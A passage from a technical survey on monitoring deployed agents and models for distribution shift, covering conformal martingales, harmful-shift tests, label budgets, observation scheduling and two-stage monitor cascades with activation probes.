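If the gap from the fixed reference is large and the rolling reference has raised no earlier alarm, the drift was probably gradual. The monitor has to log when each alarm occurred, because long after a sudden jump, the gaps from the two references look the same as they do after gradual drift. Someone must also decide when to replace the fixed reference. Ten replacements that each accept a shift of 0.3 allow a total shift of 3, so the original reference is worth keeping as well.

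The same approach works for software agents. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) compared an agent's behaviour with a record fixed when the agent was approved, and found gradual changes in its tool use that rules for single actions missed.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts how far back its reference goes based on the data. It keeps a window of recent values and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the oldest data. For values between 0 and 1, with 1,000 in the older part and 500 in the newer, the difference has to be about 0.13 at a typical setting. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the comparison more sensitive, so ADWIN can detect drift that a short window would miss. But dropping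 old data also discards the old standard of normal. Years of wear would appear as a series of small changes, each measured from a new starting point, and showing the total would still require a fixed reference.

### Conformal p-values and a betting martingale

A monitor with a fixed reference still needs a rule for how large a gap justifies an alarm, especially if it checks the gap thousands of times. Conformal test martingales, which Cai and Koutsoukos applied to camera images, provide such a rule without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution.

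The monitor first turns each new score into a conformal p-value, which depends only on the score's rank among the reference scores. It counts the reference scores that are higher than the new one, adds a random number between 0 and 1 for the new score, and divides by the total number of scores, including the new one. If 4 of 99 reference scores are higher and the random number is 0.5, the p-value is 4.5/100, or 0.045. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Small p-values become more common when scores rise.

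The monitor then keeps the account of an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − *p*:

| p-value | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Wealth | 1.40 | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.85 |

If the p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages 1, so the wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. If a change instead made every p-value 0.1, the wealth would grow by 40% with each observation and pass 100 after 14.

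Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. This holds because the game is fair, so if many gamblers each start with 1 and stop on reaching 100, their average wealth stays at 1. If more than 1% of them had reached 100, their money alone would push the average above 1. This guarantee is stronger than a mean time to false alarm, since a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.

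The guarantee requires the observations to be exchangeable, which successive video frames are not. Using one score per flight comes closer to meeting this condition, although a week of bad weather would still make scores from neighbouring flights similar. *Retrain or not retrain* proposed running such a martingale alongside a prediction model to decide when to retrain it.

### Early changes, late changes

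The standard version of the method adds each new score to the reference, so faulty scores contaminate it. Suppose the reference holds 100 nominal scores when a fault starts to produce scores higher than all of them. The first p-value is below 0.01. After 100 faulty flights, half of the reference is faulty, and the p-values average about 0.25. After 900, they average about 0.45, close to the 0.5 of normal operation. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time contamination and avoids it by keeping the reference fixed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that the effect is worst when the change comes early, because faulty data then quickly make up much of the reference.

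A fixed reference can also be inaccurate. If its scores happen to be slightly low, p-values for normal behaviour will lean towards zero and the gambler will profit from that error. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge the gambler a penalty as large as the plausible error in the reference. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a standard bound limits that error to 4.3 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed, the monitor can't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations. With only 100 reference scores, the limit is about 0.5 standard deviations.

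Late changes cause a different problem. A fair game has an average factor of 1, but a gambler who keeps betting typically loses because losses compound. With the bet above, the typical loss is about 4.4% per observation. After 1,000 quiet observations, the gambler needs about 134 p-values of 0.1 to bring their wealth back to 1, and another 14 to reach 100. The detection delay therefore grows in proportion to the quiet period, which makes this bet unsuitable for a monitor that must wait a long time for a change.

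Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this with Shaer and colleagues' method, which already includes some protection against such losses. For a sudden shift of one standard deviation, the median delay rose from 24 observations when the shift came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. Their remedy divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, with a different one starting to bet at each observation. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing but has only a small share.

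With this method, the detection delay grew by only 2 to 4 observations each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. After 4,000 normal observations, it detected 90% of the one-standard-deviation shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the older method. In a test that used an image classifier's uncertainty as the score, the median delay in detecting corrupted images after 8,000 clean ones was 51 images instead of 245.

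Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) also restart the betting at every observation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. They prove that the standard martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, while their method's delay grows with the logarithm of that time. Liu and colleagues show that the delay must grow at least logarithmically for any monitor that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. For the shift of 0.75 standard deviations used earlier, a thousandfold increase in the time before the change adds only about 25 observations to the delay.

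It is less clear how well these methods handle very slow drift. Liu and colleagues simulated gradual changes, but the slowest was 0.015 standard deviations per observation, 15 times as fast as the drone's wear, and their theory covers only sudden changes. Computation is also a concern, because the memory their efficient implementation needs grows with the square of the number of observations, and its running time grows slightly faster. A drone producing ten scores a second would reach the 12,000 observations of their timing test in 20 minutes, while one producing a single score per flight would take years.

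### Benign and harmful shifts

An alarm that reliably detects any change can still be a nuisance, because most changes don't matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts, which leave the model's performance roughly unchanged, and raise an alarm only for harmful ones. For example, if a classifier separates two kinds of object well, the share of one kind can fall from 70% to 30% without making the classifier much worse. Both covariate shift and concept shift can be benign or harmful.

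They test the error rate directly. Before deployment, an engineer measures it on labelled examples and computes an upper bound *U* that allows for sampling error. During operation, the monitor computes a lower bound *Lₜ* on the current error rate from the labels received so far, and raises an alarm when:

*Lₜ* > *U* + tolerance

Suppose the network was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test images. The monitor adds 2.5 points for sampling error and 5 points of tolerance, then raises an alarm once the lower confidence bound on the error rate in deployment exceeds 17.5%. Because the monitor checks this bound repeatedly, the bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that repeated checking quickly pushed the false-alarm rate above the intended 10%.

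A small network was trained on clean handwritten digits and then given altered ones. With a tolerance of 10 points, shifting the digits sideways or up and down was the only consistently harmful change, though it looks like the mildest to a person. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them was not consistently harmful. On photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest consistently caused harm.

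The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long record of good performance delays the alarm when conditions drift. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 images and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't reach 15% until 3,333 images later, even if every label is known. Starting a new test at each observation avoids this delay, but the computation grows with the square of the running time. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes an alternative that uses betting to test whether the current risk, rather than the average, exceeds a limit.

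### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to combine the speed of martingales with tolerance for benign shifts. WATCH uses two martingales to monitor a model that predicts a number and an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. One uses only the inputs and measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbours in earlier data. The other uses the size of the model's errors, so it needs the true values.

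When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts to adapt by training a small classifier to tell recent inputs from earlier ones. It uses the classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, then gives those kinds more weight in the reference.

For example, suppose the reference holds errors from 90 flights by day and 9 at dusk, when errors are normally larger. Only 4 of these flights, all at dusk, had larger errors than a new dusk flight. The unweighted p-value is 4.5/100, or 0.045, which looks suspicious. But if half of all flights are now at dusk, each dusk flight should count ten times as much as a day flight. The weights then total 90 for the day flights, 90 for the earlier dusk flights and 10 for the new one. The p-value becomes (40 + 5)/190, or 0.24, which reflects that the error is ordinary for dusk.

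If the error martingale still reaches its alarm level, reweighting has failed. The two martingales together suggest why:

| Input martingale | Error martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Rises | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the reference to represent |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is less certain than the table suggests. If the inputs and the correct answers changed together, both martingales would rise, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs alone.

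Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on medical spending data, with a mild shift after 500 observations. The intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but a standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and its intervals became narrower. In a test on photographs, a standard martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half of the photographs were slightly brighter than normal. WATCH raised one only at the highest brightness level, when 70% of the photographs were altered.

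For concept shifts, they compared average detection delays on three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set to 1%:

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH is no faster than a standard martingale, so its advantage is that it raises fewer alarms. Both are three to five times as fast as the error-rate test. This is probably in part because that test records only whether each true value fell inside the interval, while the martingales use the size of the error. The difference in speed nearly disappears when the designer controls the mean time to false alarm instead. With that mean set to 20,000 observations, WATCH's delays were 102, 156 and 143, and the error-rate test's were 111, 154 and 193.

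Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory. In early versions of the paper, they claimed that the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct, but a counterexample with three observations shows this is false. The corrected theorem requires that, once the earlier observations are known, their order gives no further information about the next one. This condition holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH handles, so the correction does not invalidate the experiments, but it does not hold for successive camera frames.

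WATCH can also absorb some drift. Until it starts to adapt, it adds new observations to the reference, so a slow change could contaminate the reference before the input martingale reacts. The delays above come from tests with sudden changes, which leave little time for such contamination.

### When labels are scarce

Tracking a model's errors requires knowing the correct answers, and how hard they are to get varies widely. The drone can measure how it moved a moment after predicting it, so it can track prediction errors caused by worn actuators without human labeling. But a person may have to check whether its detector missed a distant cable. If those labels arrive a week late, the alarm will also be a week late.

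Less harmful shifts take many more labels to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the detection delay shrinks as the rise in expected loss grows. Suppose a monitor must distinguish a normal error rate of 10% from a higher one, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Even with both rates known in advance, it would need roughly 100 labels to detect a rise to 20% and about 2,200 to detect a rise to 12%. If a person labels one image per day, detecting the smaller rise would take about six years.

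*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer human labels. It uses a second model to label the remaining data and corrects for that model's mistakes with the human labels. Suppose the agent's network disagrees with the second model on 12% of unlabelled images. On a smaller set that people have labelled, it disagrees with the second model on 14% and is wrong on 17%. Disagreement understates the error rate by 3 points on the labelled set, so adding 3 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 15%. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

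The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. As noise in a set of images gradually increased, the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. When a language model was given harder questions, its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The second model cut the delay by 12–20%, a useful but modest reduction. Both tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much looser than the 1% used for WATCH, and a stricter false-alarm limit would lengthen the delays.

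The labelled examples must be a fair sample of what the agent encounters. If people label only the flights that looked odd, or only those that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong.

Some methods use no labels during operation. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which extends error tracking to models that keep adjusting themselves to new data, includes one such method. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, it raised no alarm before the experiment ended. They also object that label-free methods depend on assumptions about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and that these assumptions are hard to check and may be broken by the shift itself.

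### What a monitor cannot detect without labels

The network's internal signals don't reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose blue paint on a roof used to mark a landing area, but a city where the drone delivers now uses it to mark a place to avoid. The camera images are the same as before. The network's activations, its confidence and its agreement with a second network are all computed from those images, so they are the same too. Any alarm rule based on these signals will trigger exactly as often as before.

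A covariate shift is visible in the images, but without labels the monitor can't determine whether it is harmful. The same unfamiliar images could come from a city where the network's predictions are right or from one where they are wrong. To tell which, the designer must either assume something about how the network behaves on new inputs or obtain some labels.

Labels are most useful when nothing seems wrong, but that is also when people are least willing to pay for them. Continuously labelling a small random sample of ordinary flights is the only general way to protect against a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. The smaller the sample, the longer such a change can go unnoticed.

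## Deciding how often to look

Labelling an ordinary flight takes a person's time, running a second network takes energy, and testing a drone's actuators keeps it out of service. Monitoring less often reduces these demands in quiet periods, but a change then goes unnoticed for longer. A designer can weigh these demands against the benefit of earlier detection to decide how much monitoring is worthwhile.

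### The best fixed interval

Suppose a delivery company can test a drone's actuators at a cost of *c* per test. Faults begin at random at a rate of *r* per hour, and each one costs *d* for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the company tests every *T* hours, it pays *c*/*T* per hour for tests. A fault begins halfway between two tests on average, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is:

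*c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rd*/2, is zero:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rd*))

With *c* = $1, one fault per 1,000 hours and *d* = $50, the best interval is √40, or 6.3 hours. If faults were 100 times rarer, it would be 63 hours, only ten times as long:

| Average time between faults | Interval between tests | Tests, per hour | Unnoticed faults, per hour | Total |
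|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 6.3 hours | 15.8 cents | 15.8 cents | 31.6 cents |
| 100,000 hours | 63 hours | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 100,000 hours | 632 hours | 0.2 cents | 15.8 cents | 16.0 cents |

In the last row, the company tests 100 times less often because faults are 100 times rarer. It saves very little on tests, but each fault lasts 100 times as long, so the total is five times the minimum.

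The rule works with a rough estimate of *r*. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four leads to testing at twice or half the best rate, which raises the total cost by 25%.

The same calculation can account for test errors. If 5% of tests give a false alarm and each one costs $20, false alarms add an average of $1 to each test, bringing its cost to $2 and the best interval to 8.9 hours. If the test gives no false alarms but finds a fault only half the time, the average fault lasts 1.5 intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls to 3.7 hours. If a fault starts out harmless and gets steadily worse, as wear does, the formula for the best interval has a cube root instead of a square root, so making such faults 100 times rarer justifies testing only 4.6 times less often.

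Some changes take many looks to detect. Noticing a rise in a network's error rate from 10% to 20% takes roughly 100 labels, so at *s* labels per hour the delay is about 100/*s* hours. The hourly cost is then *cs* + 100*rd*/*s*, which is lowest at *s* = √(100*rd*/*c*). If a label costs 10 cents and the other numbers stay the same, the company should buy about seven labels an hour and expect a delay of 14 hours.

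### Using the last score to schedule the next look

Looking at fixed intervals makes no use of what earlier looks found. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) describes a procedure for looking more often when recent scores were suspicious. One motivating example is a battery-powered sensor that monitors a seabird colony for months and can switch on larger sensors when something happens.

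The procedure extends Shiryaev's, which tracks the probability *p* that a change has already occurred. It has two thresholds, *B* and *A*, with *B* the lower:

- While *p* is below *B*, the monitor skips observations. After each one it skips, it raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the probability that the change occurs at any given step.
- When *p* reaches *B*, the monitor looks again and updates *p* with the likelihood ratio of each new score, as Shiryaev's procedure does.
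- When *p* exceeds *A*, the monitor raises an alarm.

The probability rises during a gap because every step is another chance for the change to have happened. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *B* is 20%, and the mean score rises from 0 to 0.75, as in the earlier examples. If *p* is at 20% when the monitor looks, the next score determines the length of the gap:

| Score | *p* after the score | Observations skipped |
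|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 2 |
| −1.1 | 8% | 14 |
| −2.0 | 4% | 18 |

A designer can usually set the thresholds separately. The probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − *A*, and *B* determines how many observations the monitor uses before the change. In one simulation, Banerjee and Veeravalli raised *B* from 10% to 70%, and the false-alarm probability stayed at 0.64%. For rare changes, *B* has to be low, because *p* climbs slowly during a gap. With one change expected in 10,000 observations, they set *B* to about 0.5% to examine a tenth of the observations.

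In its usual form, the procedure starts with *p* at zero and doesn't look until *p* reaches *B*, which would take 23 steps in the example. This is reasonable only if the agent was certainly working properly at the start. A designer who suspects a shift from the first day of service should start with a higher *p*.

### What skipping costs in delay

Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated a shift of one standard deviation, with a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and changes expected every 20 to 1,000 observations. Their procedure could skip up to 25% of the observations before the change with about the same average delay as a monitor that skipped nothing. If they allowed 10% more delay, it could skip up to 70%.

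The two-threshold procedure adds so little delay because it does most of its skipping before the change. Afterwards, high scores keep *p* above *B*, so the monitor rarely skips an observation. A monitor that skips half of its observations at random also loses half of the evidence after the change, which roughly doubles its delay when changes are rare. In the simulations, the two-threshold procedure detected changes much faster than random skipping with the same number of observations. The difference shrank when changes were frequent, because *ρ* alone then raises *p* quickly under either method.

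Much deeper cuts in observations delay detection considerably. For a shift of 0.75 and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, reducing the observations before the change to 8–10% gave average delays of 74–76 observations. This is nearly double the approximate delay of 34–43 for a monitor that skips nothing, though that approximation is probably a little low. The average delay was 181 with only 1.5% of observations and 250 with 0.33%, although changes were also more frequent in those tests.

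Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that for any fixed observation budget, the procedure becomes as fast as Shiryaev's, to first order, as false alarms become rarer. For tight budgets, the theorem applies only at false-alarm rates lower than any engineer would require. In one test that used 7.5% of the observations, the simulated delay came within about 10% of the theoretical estimate only when the false-alarm probability fell to about 10⁻²².

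### Skipping without a known rate of change

The two-threshold procedure requires *ρ*, which is usually a guess. Banerjee and Veeravalli's *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) removes this requirement by modifying CUSUM. In their version, DE-CUSUM, the running sum *W* can go below zero, and the size of the shortfall determines how many observations the monitor skips. Each skipped observation adds a constant *μ* to *W*, and the monitor starts looking again when *W* is back at zero.

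Suppose *W* is 0.02 and the next score is −1.1, which lowers *W* by 1.11. An ordinary CUSUM would reset *W* to zero and examine the next score. DE-CUSUM lets *W* fall to −1.09 and, if *μ* is 0.1, skips the next 11 observations.

The value of *μ* sets the share of observations that the monitor examines in normal operation. Each one it examines lowers *W* by *D* on average, where *D* measures how much evidence one normal score provides that nothing has changed. Each one it skips raises *W* by *μ*. Over a long quiet period the gains and losses must balance, so the share is:

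*μ* / (*μ* + *D*)

For a shift of 0.75, *D* is 0.281. With a *μ* of 0.1, the formula gives a share of 26%, and simulations with a high alarm threshold gave 25%. The formula is less accurate for larger *μ* because the monitor can skip only whole observations. With a *μ* of 0.4, the formula gives 58%, but the simulated share was 51%.

Skipping observations doesn't cause extra false alarms, because on the same data the DE-CUSUM sum is never higher than the ordinary CUSUM sum and so cannot cross the threshold first. A monitor that examines a quarter of the observations raises about a quarter as many false alarms, so the designer can lower the threshold by about ln 4 = 1.4 to offset some of the detection delay that skipping adds.

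In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations with a shift of 0.75, using half of the observations increased the delay slightly, and using a quarter increased it by about six observations. The extra delay stays the same as false alarms become rarer, so it matters less for a strict monitor. At one false alarm in 1,000 hours, skipping three quarters of the observations would lengthen the drone's average delay from about 6.2 to 6.8 seconds.

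A single very low score can also switch the monitor off for a long time. With a *μ* of 0.1, a score of −10 would cause a gap of 78 observations. Such a score is extremely unusual and may come from a broken sensor, but in a CUSUM designed for rising scores it is strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Without a limit on how far *W* can fall, the worst-case delay is infinite. Banerjee and Veeravalli therefore allow a limit *h*, so that no gap exceeds *h*/*μ* + 1 observations.

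### When the size of the change is unknown

Both procedures assume that the designer knows how scores will be distributed after the change. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) require only a range of possible distributions. They design the monitor for the least favourable one, under which evidence of the change accumulates most slowly. For example, if the mean could rise by 0.5 or more, they design for a rise of exactly 0.5. The monitor still needs only one running sum.

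In 5,000 simulated runs, a monitor designed for a shift of 0.5 was tested on an actual shift of 1. Skipping half the observations barely changed the detection delay. Skipping more lengthened the delay, but it was still shorter than with random skipping. The method requires a least favourable distribution, which doesn't exist if the score might move either up or down. A designer would then probably need a separate monitor for each direction.

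Hou and colleagues also applied the method to daily COVID-19 cases in two American counties, Allegheny and St. Louis, adding random noise to imitate a background of other infections. Infections began to rise sharply soon after the 50th day of data, and the method raised an alarm within a week. Random skipping also detected both outbreaks and was particularly fast in St. Louis County. Two outbreaks with such steep rises are a weak basis for comparing the methods.

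More recent methods let the monitor choose which measurement to take as well as whether to take one. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) presents such a method. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) also presents one, without assuming that the distribution after the change is known. A drone could use such a method to choose between a camera test, a laser test and no test.

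*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to monitor deployed prediction models on a limited budget. It cites Banerjee and Veeravalli's procedures and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, which come from two lines of research that had developed largely apart. Banerjee and Veeravalli's procedures fit the labelling problem well because they decide whether to look at the next observation before seeing it. If observations are independent, the labels therefore remain a fair sample and don't favour flights that looked odd.

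### The cost of starting and stopping

Suppose waking a sensor uses 5 units of energy and each frame it records uses 1. Waking it for every tenth frame uses 6 units per ten frames, or 0.6 per frame. Waking it once every hundred frames to record ten in a row uses 15 units, or 0.15 per frame. The monitor examines the same share of frames for a quarter of the energy, but the gaps grow from 9 frames to 90.

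Lau and Tay (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost*, represent such costs with a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the cost of going from action *i* to action *j*, where an action could be reading a particular group of sensors. They minimize the worst-case delay while limiting the average switching cost and requiring a minimum mean time to false alarm. They prove that, among schedules that don't depend on the scores, one where each choice depends only on the previous action can be optimal to first order. Such a schedule is simple enough for a small device to store.

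A schedule that ignores the scores is normally less efficient, but it can work better when communication is slow. Lau and Tay give the example of a satellite that can take more than 1,000 samples a second but needs 600–800 milliseconds to exchange messages with the ground. If a ground station had to examine each sample before choosing the next, it would receive fewer than two a second. With a schedule programmed in advance, it receives all of them, 300–400 milliseconds late. A drone whose monitor runs on a remote server could face the same choice.

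Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem with two levels of monitoring, ordinary and intensive. In *Tiered Service Architecture for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2024), a service compares at each step the expected cost of keeping a patient at the current level with the cost of switching. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2026) describes policies that use ordinary monitoring only while the patient's health is above a threshold. When switching is expensive, it usually makes sense to use separate thresholds for stepping up and stepping down, so that a patient near the boundary doesn't keep switching.

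An agent can likewise monitor more often when the risk rises. Under the square-root rule, if storms make actuator faults four times as frequent, the delivery company should test twice as often during storms.

### Checking one's own progress

An agent also has to decide how often to examine its own work. Many planners are anytime algorithms, which quickly produce a usable answer and improve it for as long as they run. A drone that hovers while its planner improves a route must choose when to stop planning and fly, and it also takes time to measure how good the route is. Computer scientists call this reasoning about computation metareasoning.

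*Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 1996) proposes scheduling these checks according to how much the algorithm's progress varies, how the value of a solution changes with time, how accurately the monitor can judge the current solution, and how much overhead a check adds. A longer paper, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), develops the approach with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible decision to find the best choice at each earlier one.

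A small example shows why variation matters. Suppose the drone loses 1 unit for each second it hovers, and another second of planning has a 50% chance of improving the route by 3 units and otherwise doesn't improve it. Planning for another second without checking gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 units on average. If a check takes 0.2 units and shows whether the route will improve, the drone can continue planning only when it will, for an average gain of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8 units. If another second always improved the route by 1.5 units, the check would reveal nothing useful and the drone would lose the 0.2 units.

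The same reasoning applies to a monitor for faults or shifts. A look is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does, either immediately or after further looks. A drone that is about to land for a routine inspection gains little from a resource-intensive test on the way down.

Deadlines make it harder to choose how often to check, because a check may use up the time needed to act on its result. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, show how to compute the best monitoring rule from a model of how long the task takes, what it costs to run and what meeting the deadline is worth. Without a model, the agent can learn the same rule from experience.

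Computing the best schedule quickly becomes impractical as the number of things to check grows. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) considers an agent whose plan depends on certain conditions, such as a delivery robot that needs a door to stay open. The full problem for a 400-step plan has 2⁴⁰⁰ states. An approximation that first solves a separate problem for each possible failure took about four hours on a 550-megahertz computer. It seemed to lose little quality, but it was compared with the exact solution only on very small problems, because larger ones were impractical to solve exactly.

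### Unknown rates and repeated frames

If a drone has flown 1,000 hours without an actuator fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the square-root rule gives a check every 3.7 hours. If the true rate is one per 1,000 hours, the company pays only 15% more than the minimum, so planning for the higher rate is reasonable.

The two-threshold procedure can be more sensitive than a fixed interval to an error in *ρ*. In the earlier example, a score of −1.1 caused a gap of 14 observations when *ρ* was 1%. If the designer had wrongly assumed 0.1% and kept the same *B*, the gap would have been about 140. The same error would make the fixed interval only about three times too long. DE-CUSUM avoids the problem because the designer chooses the share of observations directly.

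The results for both procedures also assume independent observations. When camera frames are correlated, skipping on a fixed schedule is more attractive because the skipped frames would have added little. If each score's deviation from the mean is 90% of the previous one plus random noise, examining every tenth frame preserves about 92% of the evidence of a lasting shift, provided the monitor accounts for the correlation. The guarantees for adaptive skipping don't apply to correlated frames.

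### Events that end during a gap

All the savings so far depend on the change lasting until the monitor looks again. Wear lasts, and a lens stays dirty until someone cleans it. Some changes are transient, though, and Xie and colleagues list these among the conditions that classical methods handle poorly. Their example is a power-line outage, after which the measurements pass through several temporary phases.

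A monitor that looks at a fixed interval *T* will miss an event of shorter duration *L* with probability 1 − *L*/*T*. If it examines one frame per second, it would miss half of the birds that cross the camera's view in half a second. The actuator test that runs every 6.3 hours would coincide with about one in 45,000 events that short.

A low enough limit *h* in DE-CUSUM guarantees that the monitor examines at least one frame of a brief event. At ten frames a second, the bird appears in five frames, so the monitor can skip at most four frames in a row. With *μ* at 0.1, *h* must therefore be no more than 0.3. By a rough estimate, the monitor would then examine nearly half of the frames instead of a quarter.

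Checking one frame may still not be enough. If the monitor is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 hours, that frame's score must reach about 5.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the shift needed when the monitor checks all five frames. Skipping frames therefore works much better for drift than for sudden danger. A designer can schedule a compute-heavy check for wear, but a check for obstacles should run on every frame or nearly every frame.

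Even when a hazard persists, a gap in monitoring reduces the time available for stopping. The drone flying towards an undetected tree had 2.5 seconds to raise an alarm. If a one-second gap began at the start of that time, only 1.5 seconds would remain for gathering evidence. For a CUSUM with one false alarm in 1,000 hours to raise the alarm in time, the missed tree would then have to shift the score by about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1.2.

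## Running a cheap monitor first and a costly one on demand

A check that runs on every frame has to use little computation, and such checks make more mistakes. A designer can compensate by sending the frames that this first check flags to a slower, more accurate one, such as a large vision-language model or a person. This two-stage monitor, or cascade, needs little computation when the first check flags few frames. It runs into difficulty when conditions change for many agents at once, because they all need the slower check at the same time.

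### What a pair of checks costs and catches

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per step and passes 2% of steps to a second check that uses 100. The average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per step, compared with 100 for running the second check on every step.

If the first check catches 90% of real events and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The second check never receives the events that the first one missed, so even a perfect second check would raise the total only to 90%.

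The first check alone would therefore catch more events than the pair. The reason to add a second check is to remove false alarms. Suppose the agent takes ten steps a second and the second check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps:

| Monitor | Average cost per step | Events missed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1 | 10% | 720 |
| Second check on every step | 100 | 5% | 360 |
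| Both in sequence | 3 | 14.5% | 7 |

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated errors. But glare that causes a false alarm in the first check may also cause one in the second, so the pair would raise more false alarms than the table shows. Correlation helps the pair detect real events, because the events that the first check catches are probably easier than average for the second to catch.

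Since the second check removes most false alarms, the first can use a lower threshold than if it raised alarms itself. Suppose the first check catches 99% of events when it passes on 10% of steps, compared with 90% when it passes on 2%. The pair would then catch 94% of events and use 11 units per step. If one step in 10,000 contains an event, the 8 extra units per step are worthwhile when catching an event that would otherwise be missed is worth more than about 940,000 units, or 9,400 runs of the second check.

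The first check can also settle the clear cases itself. It accepts steps that score below a lower threshold, raises an alarm on those above an upper one, and passes only the rest to the second check. If 40% of the events to be caught score above the upper threshold, 50% between the two and 10% below the lower, and the second check catches 95% of the events it receives, the pair catches 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 87.5%. The drawback is that the second check never reviews the first check's most confident false alarms.

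### Probes in front of larger classifiers

Companies that run language models for the public have published some of the best measurements of two-stage monitors. They want to check every request for signs of misuse or danger, but doing so with a second language model could double the computation. A probe needs much less computation because, like the probes in robot policies, it reads activations that the monitored model has already computed.

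In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger language-model monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor 55%.

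Neither result is good enough for a monitor that interrupts users directly. A probe used as a first stage can raise many more false alarms, because each one only triggers a run of the second model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-alarm rates of 20–40% might be acceptable there, since the probe then catches far more. When the probe takes almost no computation, the total depends almost entirely on the share of conversations it passes on, so passing on 20–40% reduces computation by at most a factor of about 2.5 to 5. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, a cascade that sent the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model performed as well as running that model on every conversation. They estimate that cascades generally reduce computation by a factor of two to three.

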